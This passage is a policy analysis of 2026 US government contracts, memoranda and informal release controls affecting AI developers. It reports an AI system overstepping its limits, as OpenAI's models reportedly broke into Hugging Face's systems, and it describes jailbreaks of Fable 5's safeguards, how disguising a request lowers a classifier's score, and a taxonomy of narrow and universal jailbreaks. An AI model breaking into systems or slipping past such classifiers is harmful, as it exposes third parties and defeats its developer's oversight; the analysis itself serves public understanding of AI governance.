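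Google followed in April, amending an existing contract so that the military could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*, which drew on a report in The Information. A Google spokesperson said the company still supported a consensus against using AI for "surveillance or autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight", as quoted in *Google's Gemini AI Cleared for Classified Pentagon Operations*. This wording is looser on surveillance than Anthropic's position, because it can be read to allow surveillance with human oversight, while Anthropic would have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans even with that oversight.

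| | OpenAI | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the Pentagon may do | "All lawful purposes" | "All lawful use" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control; cloud only | Existing law and agreed safety mechanisms, according to Lewin | Public support for "appropriate human oversight" |
| Surveillance of Americans | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased data | Existing law and agreed safety mechanisms, according to Lewin | Public support for "appropriate human oversight" |
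| How the terms became known | Extracts published by OpenAI | Officials' statements | An unnamed source and a spokesperson |

Google has set one limit by choosing which projects it joins. In February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. A company can stay out of a contest without the Pentagon's agreement and without being accused of trying to control military operations. But staying out gives it no say over what the military builds with a general-purpose model it has already supplied.

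Many Google employees wanted the company to refuse the classified deal altogether. Hours before the news broke, more than 560 of them published an open letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. More than 600 people eventually signed it, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents.

A similar protest had worked in 2018, when Google was helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage under Project Maven, the forerunner of the targeting system that later ran partly on Claude. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter against the work, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Fortune (2026) wrote that this time the leadership "dug in its heels".

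The 2026 letter may have failed simply because it had far fewer signatures than the 2018 one, from a much larger workforce. The exclusion may also have influenced Google's executives, though there is no direct evidence that it did. In 2018 Google risked losing one contract, but by April 2026 its executives had seen the government try to cut a developer off from every company that did business with the military. Pentagon officials had worried in February that Amodei's refusal would encourage engineers elsewhere to demand similar limits. Some engineers at Google did, without success.

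The Pentagon eventually signed classified agreements with OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and a startup called Reflection, according to a summary carried by the news aggregator FeedBagel.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency with a national security role. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum. Much of it is about buying AI faster and from more suppliers, and agencies had 120 days to revise their procurement procedures accordingly.

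The provision that matters most for developers' safety decisions requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary is able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* described this as a ban on vendors "pulling the plug", but it also covers changes that leave the system running.

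A good argument for such a rule is that an army that relies on software in combat cannot let a supplier switch it off or alter it without warning, whatever the supplier's motives. Because the rule concerns technical capability, it also applies equally to developers that officials like, whereas the Pentagon justified Anthropic's designation largely by its distrust of the company's leaders.

The rule is much easier to meet with some ways of delivering a model than with others. Anthropic already came close to complying on the technical side, because it had no access to the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud and says it can update them at its discretion, so it can change what the system does and stop it from answering. The memorandum therefore puts most at risk the feature that OpenAI presented as its main improvement on Anthropic's agreement.

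The two could be compatible if OpenAI's contract, or a later amendment, counts as the government's approval of routine updates. The memorandum neither mentions advance approval nor rules it out.

The wording is unclear in other places too. The phrase about knowledge and approval comes at the end of the list, so it might apply only to modifying a system. On that reading, a company could not have the power to disable a system even with permission. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), supports the more natural reading that approval would make any of these acts acceptable. However, it omits the word "materially", and without that word the rule would cover even trivial changes. The memorandum is the authoritative text, and it defines terms such as "steerability" but not "materially", "degrade" or "modify".

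The memorandum also requires agencies, to the extent the law permits, to end contracts with any company that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy, including contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract and may make it liable for costs, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

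It is hard to tell what counts as such conduct, because the policy consists of instructions to agencies. They are told to assure that AI systems are reliable and controllable, and also to make the most advanced models available "without delay". A company that repeatedly switched off military systems would clearly be acting against the policy. An official might also try to say the same of a developer that kept asking for limits on use, or that held back a new model for more safety tests. Because the conduct must be a repeated pattern, a company should be protected from losing its contracts over one disagreement.

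Agency heads can make exceptions of up to a year when they need a company for national security purposes, such as operational needs, testing or sharing threat intelligence. They must report each exception in writing to two of the president's senior advisers within 30 days. The memorandum neither allows nor forbids renewing an exception. Several agencies wanted access to Mythos at the time, and an exception would let them use it while the administration was still fighting its developer in court. The developer would then depend on a permission that could lapse every year.

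On surveillance, the memorandum prohibits "unauthorized or unlawful" activities and requires agencies to respect civil liberties. Neither provision covers the lawful purchase of personal data that Amodei had complained about. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Protection beyond current law would have to come from Congress or from contract language like OpenAI's.

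### The General Services Administration's clause

On March 6, 2026, a week after the exclusion, GSA circulated a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), for its government-wide contracts. The clause would have given the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted.

The draft also went further than the "all lawful purposes" term, which concerns what a customer may do. Under GSA's text, the system itself "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the developer's "discretionary policies". The requirement would also have affected developers without a government contract, because a contractor reselling their models would have been responsible for making them comply.

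The draft did not define what counted as a discretionary policy. It added that developers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) concluded that the rule would have affected refusals caused by filters and other guardrails that operate while a model is in use, where these go beyond what the law requires.

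Under the draft, a developer could apparently have kept a refusal trained into the model, but not the same refusal from a separate filter. Filters are quicker to build and easier to adjust, and a developer can switch one off for a single customer. The draft would therefore have discouraged the more flexible of the two safeguards.

Industry objected strongly to the license and to a ban on foreign components that would have covered open-source software. GSA published a new version on June 17, twelve days after Trump signed his memorandum. It removed both the lawful-purpose license and the ban on refusals, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). The new version let the government use a model only for the work described in the contract, and only with its commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's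 *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

After more than 75 further comments, GSA issued the clause at the end of September as a "class deviation", a departure from its own purchasing rules that takes effect without a full rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not list the return of either provision among the changes. The clause mostly drops the "unbiased AI principles" from the 2025 "woke AI" order and instead calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective. The government may test a model for bias, truthfulness and safety, and may suspend its use at any time.

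The clause took effect on October 19 and was still in force in late November, with formal rulemaking to come (Zava, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, 2026). It overrides any conflicting terms of service (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026). But without a lawful-purpose license, a usage policy has much less to conflict with, so a developer selling to civilian agencies can probably keep its usage limits.

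GSA's retreat shows that developers could still change the government's terms when they objected together through an ordinary comment process. They could object more freely than Anthropic could in February because GSA was buying office tools rather than software for war, no single company had to refuse in public, and contractors that resell AI had as much reason to complain as the companies that train it.

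### Adding a safety filter to a deployed model

Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak that makes its model give working instructions for seizing control of a water treatment plant. Retraining would take weeks, so the developer builds a classifier that blocks the dangerous answers. In tests, the classifier also blocks one in 500 legitimate requests about cybersecurity. A government team that sends 10,000 such requests a day would see about 20 refusals a day. The developer wants to switch the classifier on tonight for everybody.

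A developer can add a new filter for its ordinary customers without asking permission, and it probably can for a civilian agency under GSA's final clause. The clause requires the contractor to tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes the model perform worse. A new filter strengthens the safeguards, so the developer would have to give notice only if 20 wrongful refusals a day count as worse performance. A cautious developer would send the notice anyway. The agency could then stop using the model, but the developer would not have needed its permission to add the filter.

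GSA's March draft would have made the developer's choice harder. Unless a law required the filter, officials could have called it a discretionary policy and treated every blocked answer as a breach, even when the request was dangerous.

Whether a developer can add a new filter to a model the Pentagon uses depends on where the model runs. If the military has its own copy on a classified network, as it did with Claude, the developer can only offer a new version and wait for the Pentagon to test and install it. If the model runs in the developer's cloud under terms like OpenAI's, the developer can technically switch the filter on right away, and OpenAI's description of its agreement suggests that this is allowed. The published contract extracts do not settle what happens when the filter blocks a lawful request. The Pentagon could cite the phrase "all lawful purposes", and OpenAI could cite its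 discretion over safeguards, which it described in its statement without quoting the contract.

The June memorandum makes the cloud case more doubtful. It applies to an AI "system", which would normally include the filters as well as the model, so the developer cannot safely rely on having left the model untouched. A filter that affects a handful of requests in thousands might not be a material change, but those requests could be the ones that matter most to a unit that defends water plants. The 20 wrongful refusals might also count as degrading the system. If the change is material or degrades the system, the developer needs the government's approval first.

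The memorandum sets no deadline for approval, makes no exception for emergencies, and does not name the official who decides, though an agency's contracts could supply all three. Until somebody approves the filter, the military would be using a model with a known flaw that the developer had already fixed for the public. The government might prefer to wait a few days if its users are trustworthy and the filter could disrupt an operation by wrongly refusing a request. Waiting would be a worse choice if an intruder already had access to one of the government's accounts.

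A developer that added one filter without approval would be unlikely to lose its contracts, since the memorandum requires a repeated pattern. But developers find new jailbreaks all the time, and a hostile official might see ten urgent, unapproved fixes in a year as such a pattern. The developer could reduce that risk by giving national security customers a version of the filter that only flags dangerous requests, much as the monitor in Claude Gov does. The agency would then decide how to respond to each warning, but the dangerous answers would still get through until it did.

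## Informal government requests about Mythos and GPT-5.6

Procurement rules affect a developer mainly through its government contracts. In spring 2026, White House officials also began using requests with no legal force to influence which private customers could use the most capable models. In April they objected to Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. In June they asked OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 to only a small group of customers. Between these two requests, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models, and by September OpenAI was routinely taking part in it.

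### Who could use Mythos Preview

Anthropic decided on its own in early April not to release Mythos Preview, the first version of Mythos, to the public. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic let about 50 organizations run the model on their own systems so they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

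Federal agencies soon wanted access too. Lin's March injunction had left civilian agencies free to use Anthropic's products. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the electric grid and the financial system, and Mythos could show them where both were vulnerable. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quoted an administration official as saying that "every agency except War" wanted Anthropic's technology. A second official accused the company of "fear tactics" and said it was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government".

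The second official was right that Mythos improved Anthropic's position. On April 17 Amodei met Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). But fear alone does not explain the agencies' interest, because they were asking for a model whose abilities they could test themselves. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, told Axios that when one agency's contract dispute becomes policy for the whole administration, other agencies look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

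By late April the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos, and Anthropic was planning to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120 organizations. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the expansion. On the record, it said only that it was "balancing innovation and security while cooperating with the private sector". An unnamed official told Bloomberg more specifically that the White House objected because the model could be misused and because Anthropic might not have enough computing power to serve 120 organizations without slowing down the government's own use of it.

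The security concern had some basis. On the day Anthropic announced its limited release, a small group of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos. Each additional company with access adds employees and accounts that an intruder could exploit. But a company without Mythos cannot use it to find its own security flaws, and other models were catching up. Axios wrote in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities. Denying access to 70 companies would therefore have delayed their defenses, while similar hacking tools would soon have been available anyway.

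Anthropic disputed the other reason, a shortage of compute. A spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional participants with the government. The claim about compute is hard to fully accept, because Anthropic was trying to raise money at the time, partly to run Mythos at scale. But even if compute was short, the White House didn't have to block the expansion, because Anthropic could have guaranteed the NSA a fixed share of its capacity and divided the rest among the companies.

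The White House issued no written decision, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight it gave to the risk of misuse and how much to slow service. The difference matters because officials who worry about misuse are trying to protect the public, but a government worried about slow service is acting as a customer that wants to be served first. Customers normally pay for priority, and they do not get to choose the supplier's other customers.

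Anthropic eventually reached about the scale it had planned. On June 26 the government allowed it to release Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to more than 100 US institutions (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It is unclear how many of the 70 companies from April were among them. The decision partly lifted the export-control order that had taken the model offline two weeks earlier. Anthropic's civilian government business also grew, and by September federal agencies could use its newer Fable 5.1 model (FedScoop, 2026, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*).

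The Pentagon had punished Anthropic for limiting how its models could be used, but in the Mythos dispute, White House officials wanted the company to be more restrictive than it had chosen to be.

### Executive Order 14409

Because of Mythos, some administration officials became convinced that the government needed a regular way to examine new models before release. In early May the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carries out such tests. The White House then drafted an executive order and invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign it on May 21.

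The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already on their way. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become a licensing system and help China catch up. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had also lobbied against the draft, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Bessent, however, reportedly wanted Trump to sign, and more than 60 of the president's political allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

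Trump signed an order nearly identical to the draft on June 2. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before the developer's other partners received it, and the final order reduced this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm. A shorter period puts a developer at less of a disadvantage against its competitors, but it also gives the testers less time. Critics had already questioned whether CAISI could keep up, because AI companies had recently released six models in three months.

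The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about the government's own computer defenses. Its third section sets out the review:

- Several agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
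- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
- If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
- The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often described them as a wait before public release. The order doesn't limit how long a model can stay restricted to those partners, so the public could wait considerably longer.

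The threshold also covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, points out that an intelligence agency makes the determination, rather than a civilian body such as the one that sets technical standards. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer may not know how close its model is to the threshold unless officials share their assessment.

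Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer gives developers limited protection. Officials cannot cite the section as a source of licensing power, but the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

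SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress". He saw no obvious basis in existing national security law for forcing a company to submit a model. He is probably right, but officials have less need to compel testing if they can make it hard to sell an untested model.

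This helps explain why people with very different politics disliked the order. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Both criticisms can be right, because the order requires nothing of developers, but officials have other ways to penalize those that refuse to cooperate.

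### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI started showing GPT-5.6 to the government about a month before its launch. In the week of the launch, the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked the company to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before releasing it. A source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

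On June 24 Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two days later OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected the government to approve each customer or to allow so few, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

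OpenAI described the arrangement in softer terms, writing that "at their request" it was starting with trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported the company's explanation that it sent officials names and received feedback. Whether this amounts to approval depends on whether OpenAI could have kept a customer that officials objected to.

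OpenAI also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. It said it had agreed to the arrangement because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

OpenAI's own safety process had not required such a small launch. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 fell below the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the model found the beginnings of an attack but did not produce one that worked. OpenAI had also used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own system and find weaknesses. Officials had good reason not to rely only on this assessment, since OpenAI was eager to sell the model, but that is a reason for independent testing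 rather than for letting officials review a list of customers.

CAISI carried out more tests over the next two weeks, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model broadly on July 9, 13 days after the limited launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8, describes the extra testing but mentions no flaw that the testers found, so it is hard to judge how much the delay improved safety.

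A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said the June order bars mandatory licensing, but that claim overstates the effect of the order's disclaimer.

If the official is right, OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. This is hard to believe, because OpenAI had told reporters that officials supported a wider launch as long as the additional testing raised no concerns, and that condition works much like an approval. The White House also had a reason to avoid the word "approval", because it had just issued an order disclaiming any power to license models.

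### When a request works like an order

A company that receives a government request has to consider what officials might do if it refuses. In June 2026, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made this easy to imagine. On June 12, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic only about 90 minutes' notice of its export-control order, according to Quartz (2026). Lutnick, who runs the department, spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6 twelve days later. Even if Lutnick made no threat, Altman could have had Anthropic's recent treatment in mind.

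Even a small risk of a shutdown order can make it cheaper for a developer to agree to an informal request. For example, if agreeing costs 13 days of sales and refusing might lead to an order that takes the model offline for 60 days, agreeing is cheaper whenever the chance of an order is above about 22%. If a shutdown would also drive away customers worth another 70 days of sales, that threshold falls to 10%. A company could therefore comply even if it were convinced that the request was pointless.

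OpenAI also received no order that it could challenge in court, and the White House maintained that OpenAI had made the decision itself.

Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, said the country had been under an "informal" licensing system since Mythos, without consistent rules or firm limits on the government's power. A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. Without them, officials could delay one company's model for a month and let a favored rival launch at once, and the first company would struggle to prove unfair treatment.

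Officials restricted GPT-5.6 too, even though OpenAI had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did. This suggests that they were worried about hacking ability and were not just looking for new ways to punish Anthropic. But they did not treat the two companies equally. OpenAI could negotiate a limited launch in advance, while Anthropic received a binding order three days after releasing its models.

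There is also a good case that OpenAI was right to cooperate. It had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of a similar order cannot fully explain its actions. The government may have intelligence about which foreign hackers are looking for such a tool and what they plan to attack, and a developer would struggle to learn this on its own. A 13-day delay is worth accepting if it has a real chance of preventing a serious attack. If releasing the model sooner had proved to be a mistake, OpenAI could have withdrawn it, but that would not have undone an attack that had already happened.

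A developer can also benefit from cooperating. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) lists added credibility and access to trusted customers among the possible advantages, though the law firm advises companies to check how the government will protect their secrets.

Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the voluntary review, although they recognized that a classified benchmark lets officials favor some companies over others. They argued that without a settled process, the government would still get access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that varied by case. They also argued that if a serious attack then occurred, a White House under pressure would probably improvise something much harsher. The GPT-5.6 request came a month after they wrote this and was close to what they had warned about, because the June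 order existed but the agencies had not yet worked out its procedures.

The public evidence suggests that OpenAI took part in the testing willingly but accepted the customer list reluctantly. It objected mainly to the terms being improvised, and Anthropic shared that objection. By late June both companies were pressing the administration to adopt a fixed procedure for reviewing new models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of June 27.

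### How the review has worked since August

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. The next day it went through the document with more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It did not publish the framework or let attendees scan or photograph it, so companies that had helped negotiate the rules had to rely largely on memory to follow them.

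Much of what the public knows about the framework comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, which cites people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

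These security measures make sense, because a thief would get an unreleased model's abilities without its safeguards. Officials also learn more about what customers will receive by testing a nearly finished model. But testing this late leaves the developer little time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch, and strict limits on access could slow the company's own final safety tests.

The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is harder to justify on safety grounds. A developer can add a filter to a closed model or switch it off, but it cannot recall an open model once people have copied it. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open model than for an equally capable closed one. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering whether to extend the framework to open models.

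The secrecy drew criticism. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, accepted that the government might need to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules". Before the meeting, five Democratic senators had asked the White House to explain its standards for evaluating models.

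Chilson's distinction is useful. Publishing the test questions could help a developer train its model to score below the threshold, or show an attacker which abilities the government fears most. The government could publish the timetable, the responsible officials and the grounds for objecting to a release without either risk. Doing so would also help smaller developers. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry worries that companies outside the meetings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

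Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that even the participants did not know how to approach the government, who would have access to their models or exactly which models the framework covered. One source said the government's definition of a covered model amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that models caused before their release. In July, OpenAI had confirmed one such incident, in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

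A review with vague rules may change what companies do as much as one with clear rules, because a developer that is unsure whether its model qualifies has good reason to submit it anyway. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the system "soft compliance" in Gao (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In her view, once the White House decides a model is a national security risk, its developer has no real room to refuse.

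OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most important model known to have gone through the review that autumn. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the review "a productive process" and stressed that it was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it."

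OpenAI had already slowed Astra's release to add its own safety tests. On September 3, it gave the model to a limited set of organizations and planned to open it to paying customers within days, as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the strongest hacking capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous than GPT-5.6 but planned a shorter period of limited access before general release. This may be because officials had finished their testing before the launch this time, or because OpenAI's own restrictions already met their concerns. The company and the government both wanted a cautious release, and neither published the results of the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed anything.

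Later in September, OpenAI pulled the release of its next model, GPT-6.1, after widespread worries about security (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). At the end of the month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI met Trump and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which calls for independent audits and strong internal controls. It is also voluntary, and the headline of Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* presents it as a moral obligation, so a company that breaks it would risk its reputation and its relations with the administration, but not a legal penalty.

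## The export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a binding order that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter filter, after Anthropic promised the government closer cooperation. In OpenAI's case, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House only asked the company to limit GPT-5.6.

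### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model. On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, such as one about hacking or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the launch several times and heard no objection.

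Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past one of Fable's safeguards. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a White House call about another subject, and officials urged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Bessent. He did so the same day (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*), but stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading model, not just Anthropic's.

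At least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning. The White House asked the NSA to help review the problem. The agency said it believed users could remove Fable's guardrails, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

The White House and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours". A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not explain the threat. Sacks, by then an outside adviser to Trump, wrote on X that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. People close to Anthropic deny that it refused to fix anything. The accounts could both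 be partly true if Amodei argued that the problem was minor and refused to shut the models down while they discussed it.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

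The order formally allowed US citizens and permanent residents to keep using both models, so it demanded less than a shutdown. A company that could verify nationality might have complied by blocking everyone else. American criminals could then still have used the supposedly dangerous jailbreak, while a British hospital would have lost access. An export control was therefore a poor tool for fixing a flaw in a safeguard, and it worked for that purpose only because Anthropic could not apply it selectively.

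### The return in two stages

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday. The first talks ended on Tuesday, June 16, without an agreement. Over the next ten days, Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei mostly stayed out of the talks. People familiar with the talks said this had reduced friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

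On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of US organizations. The permission also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Albergotti and Smith reported that Lutnick cited "significant progress" and wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". His letter left Fable 5 offline.

The order in which the models returned makes more sense if officials cared most about who had access than if they cared most about the jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, yet officials first brought back Mythos, which had fewer safeguards. Officials could approve every Mythos customer by name, but could not do this for Fable because it was open to the public.

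Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In his letter, he reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments", according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government both accepted that Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about how much danger this created. The danger depends on how Fable's classifiers work.

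A developer has to choose where a classifier draws the line between harmless and harmful requests. Suppose the classifier scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 100 (clearly dangerous), and requests become truly harmful at 70. If the developer blocks everything above 70, a user can get a request that scores 80 through by disguising it well enough to lower its score by 15 points. If the developer blocks everything above 40, the same disguise lowers the score to 65, and the classifier still blocks the request. The disguise would work only on a milder request, such as one that scores 50, which was probably harmless anyway.

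Anthropic calls the range between 40 and 70 in this example a safety margin. Users who send legitimate requests in that range get refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company gave Fable a much larger margin than it gave any earlier model, knowing this would frustrate people.

Jailbreaks differ in how far they reach past such a filter:

- A minor jailbreak gets an answer that lies inside the safety margin and is very unlikely to help an attacker.
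- A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior.
- A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviors, such as most kinds of hacking.

Anthropic classed Amazon's finding as minor. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable, although the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours looking for weaknesses before the launch.

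No developer can currently promise that a model will resist every jailbreak. A request to examine software for weaknesses can look the same whether the sender maintains that software or plans to attack it, so a filter that blocks every possible attacker also blocks defenders. Testers also can't try every way of phrasing a request. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) predicted that somebody would eventually find universal jailbreaks.

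Anthropic had a commercial interest in this argument, but many security experts agree with it. The company used several layers of protection so that any jailbreak would be either narrow or hard to develop, and monitoring would catch the people using it. To support the monitoring, it had started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days, which some customers disliked.

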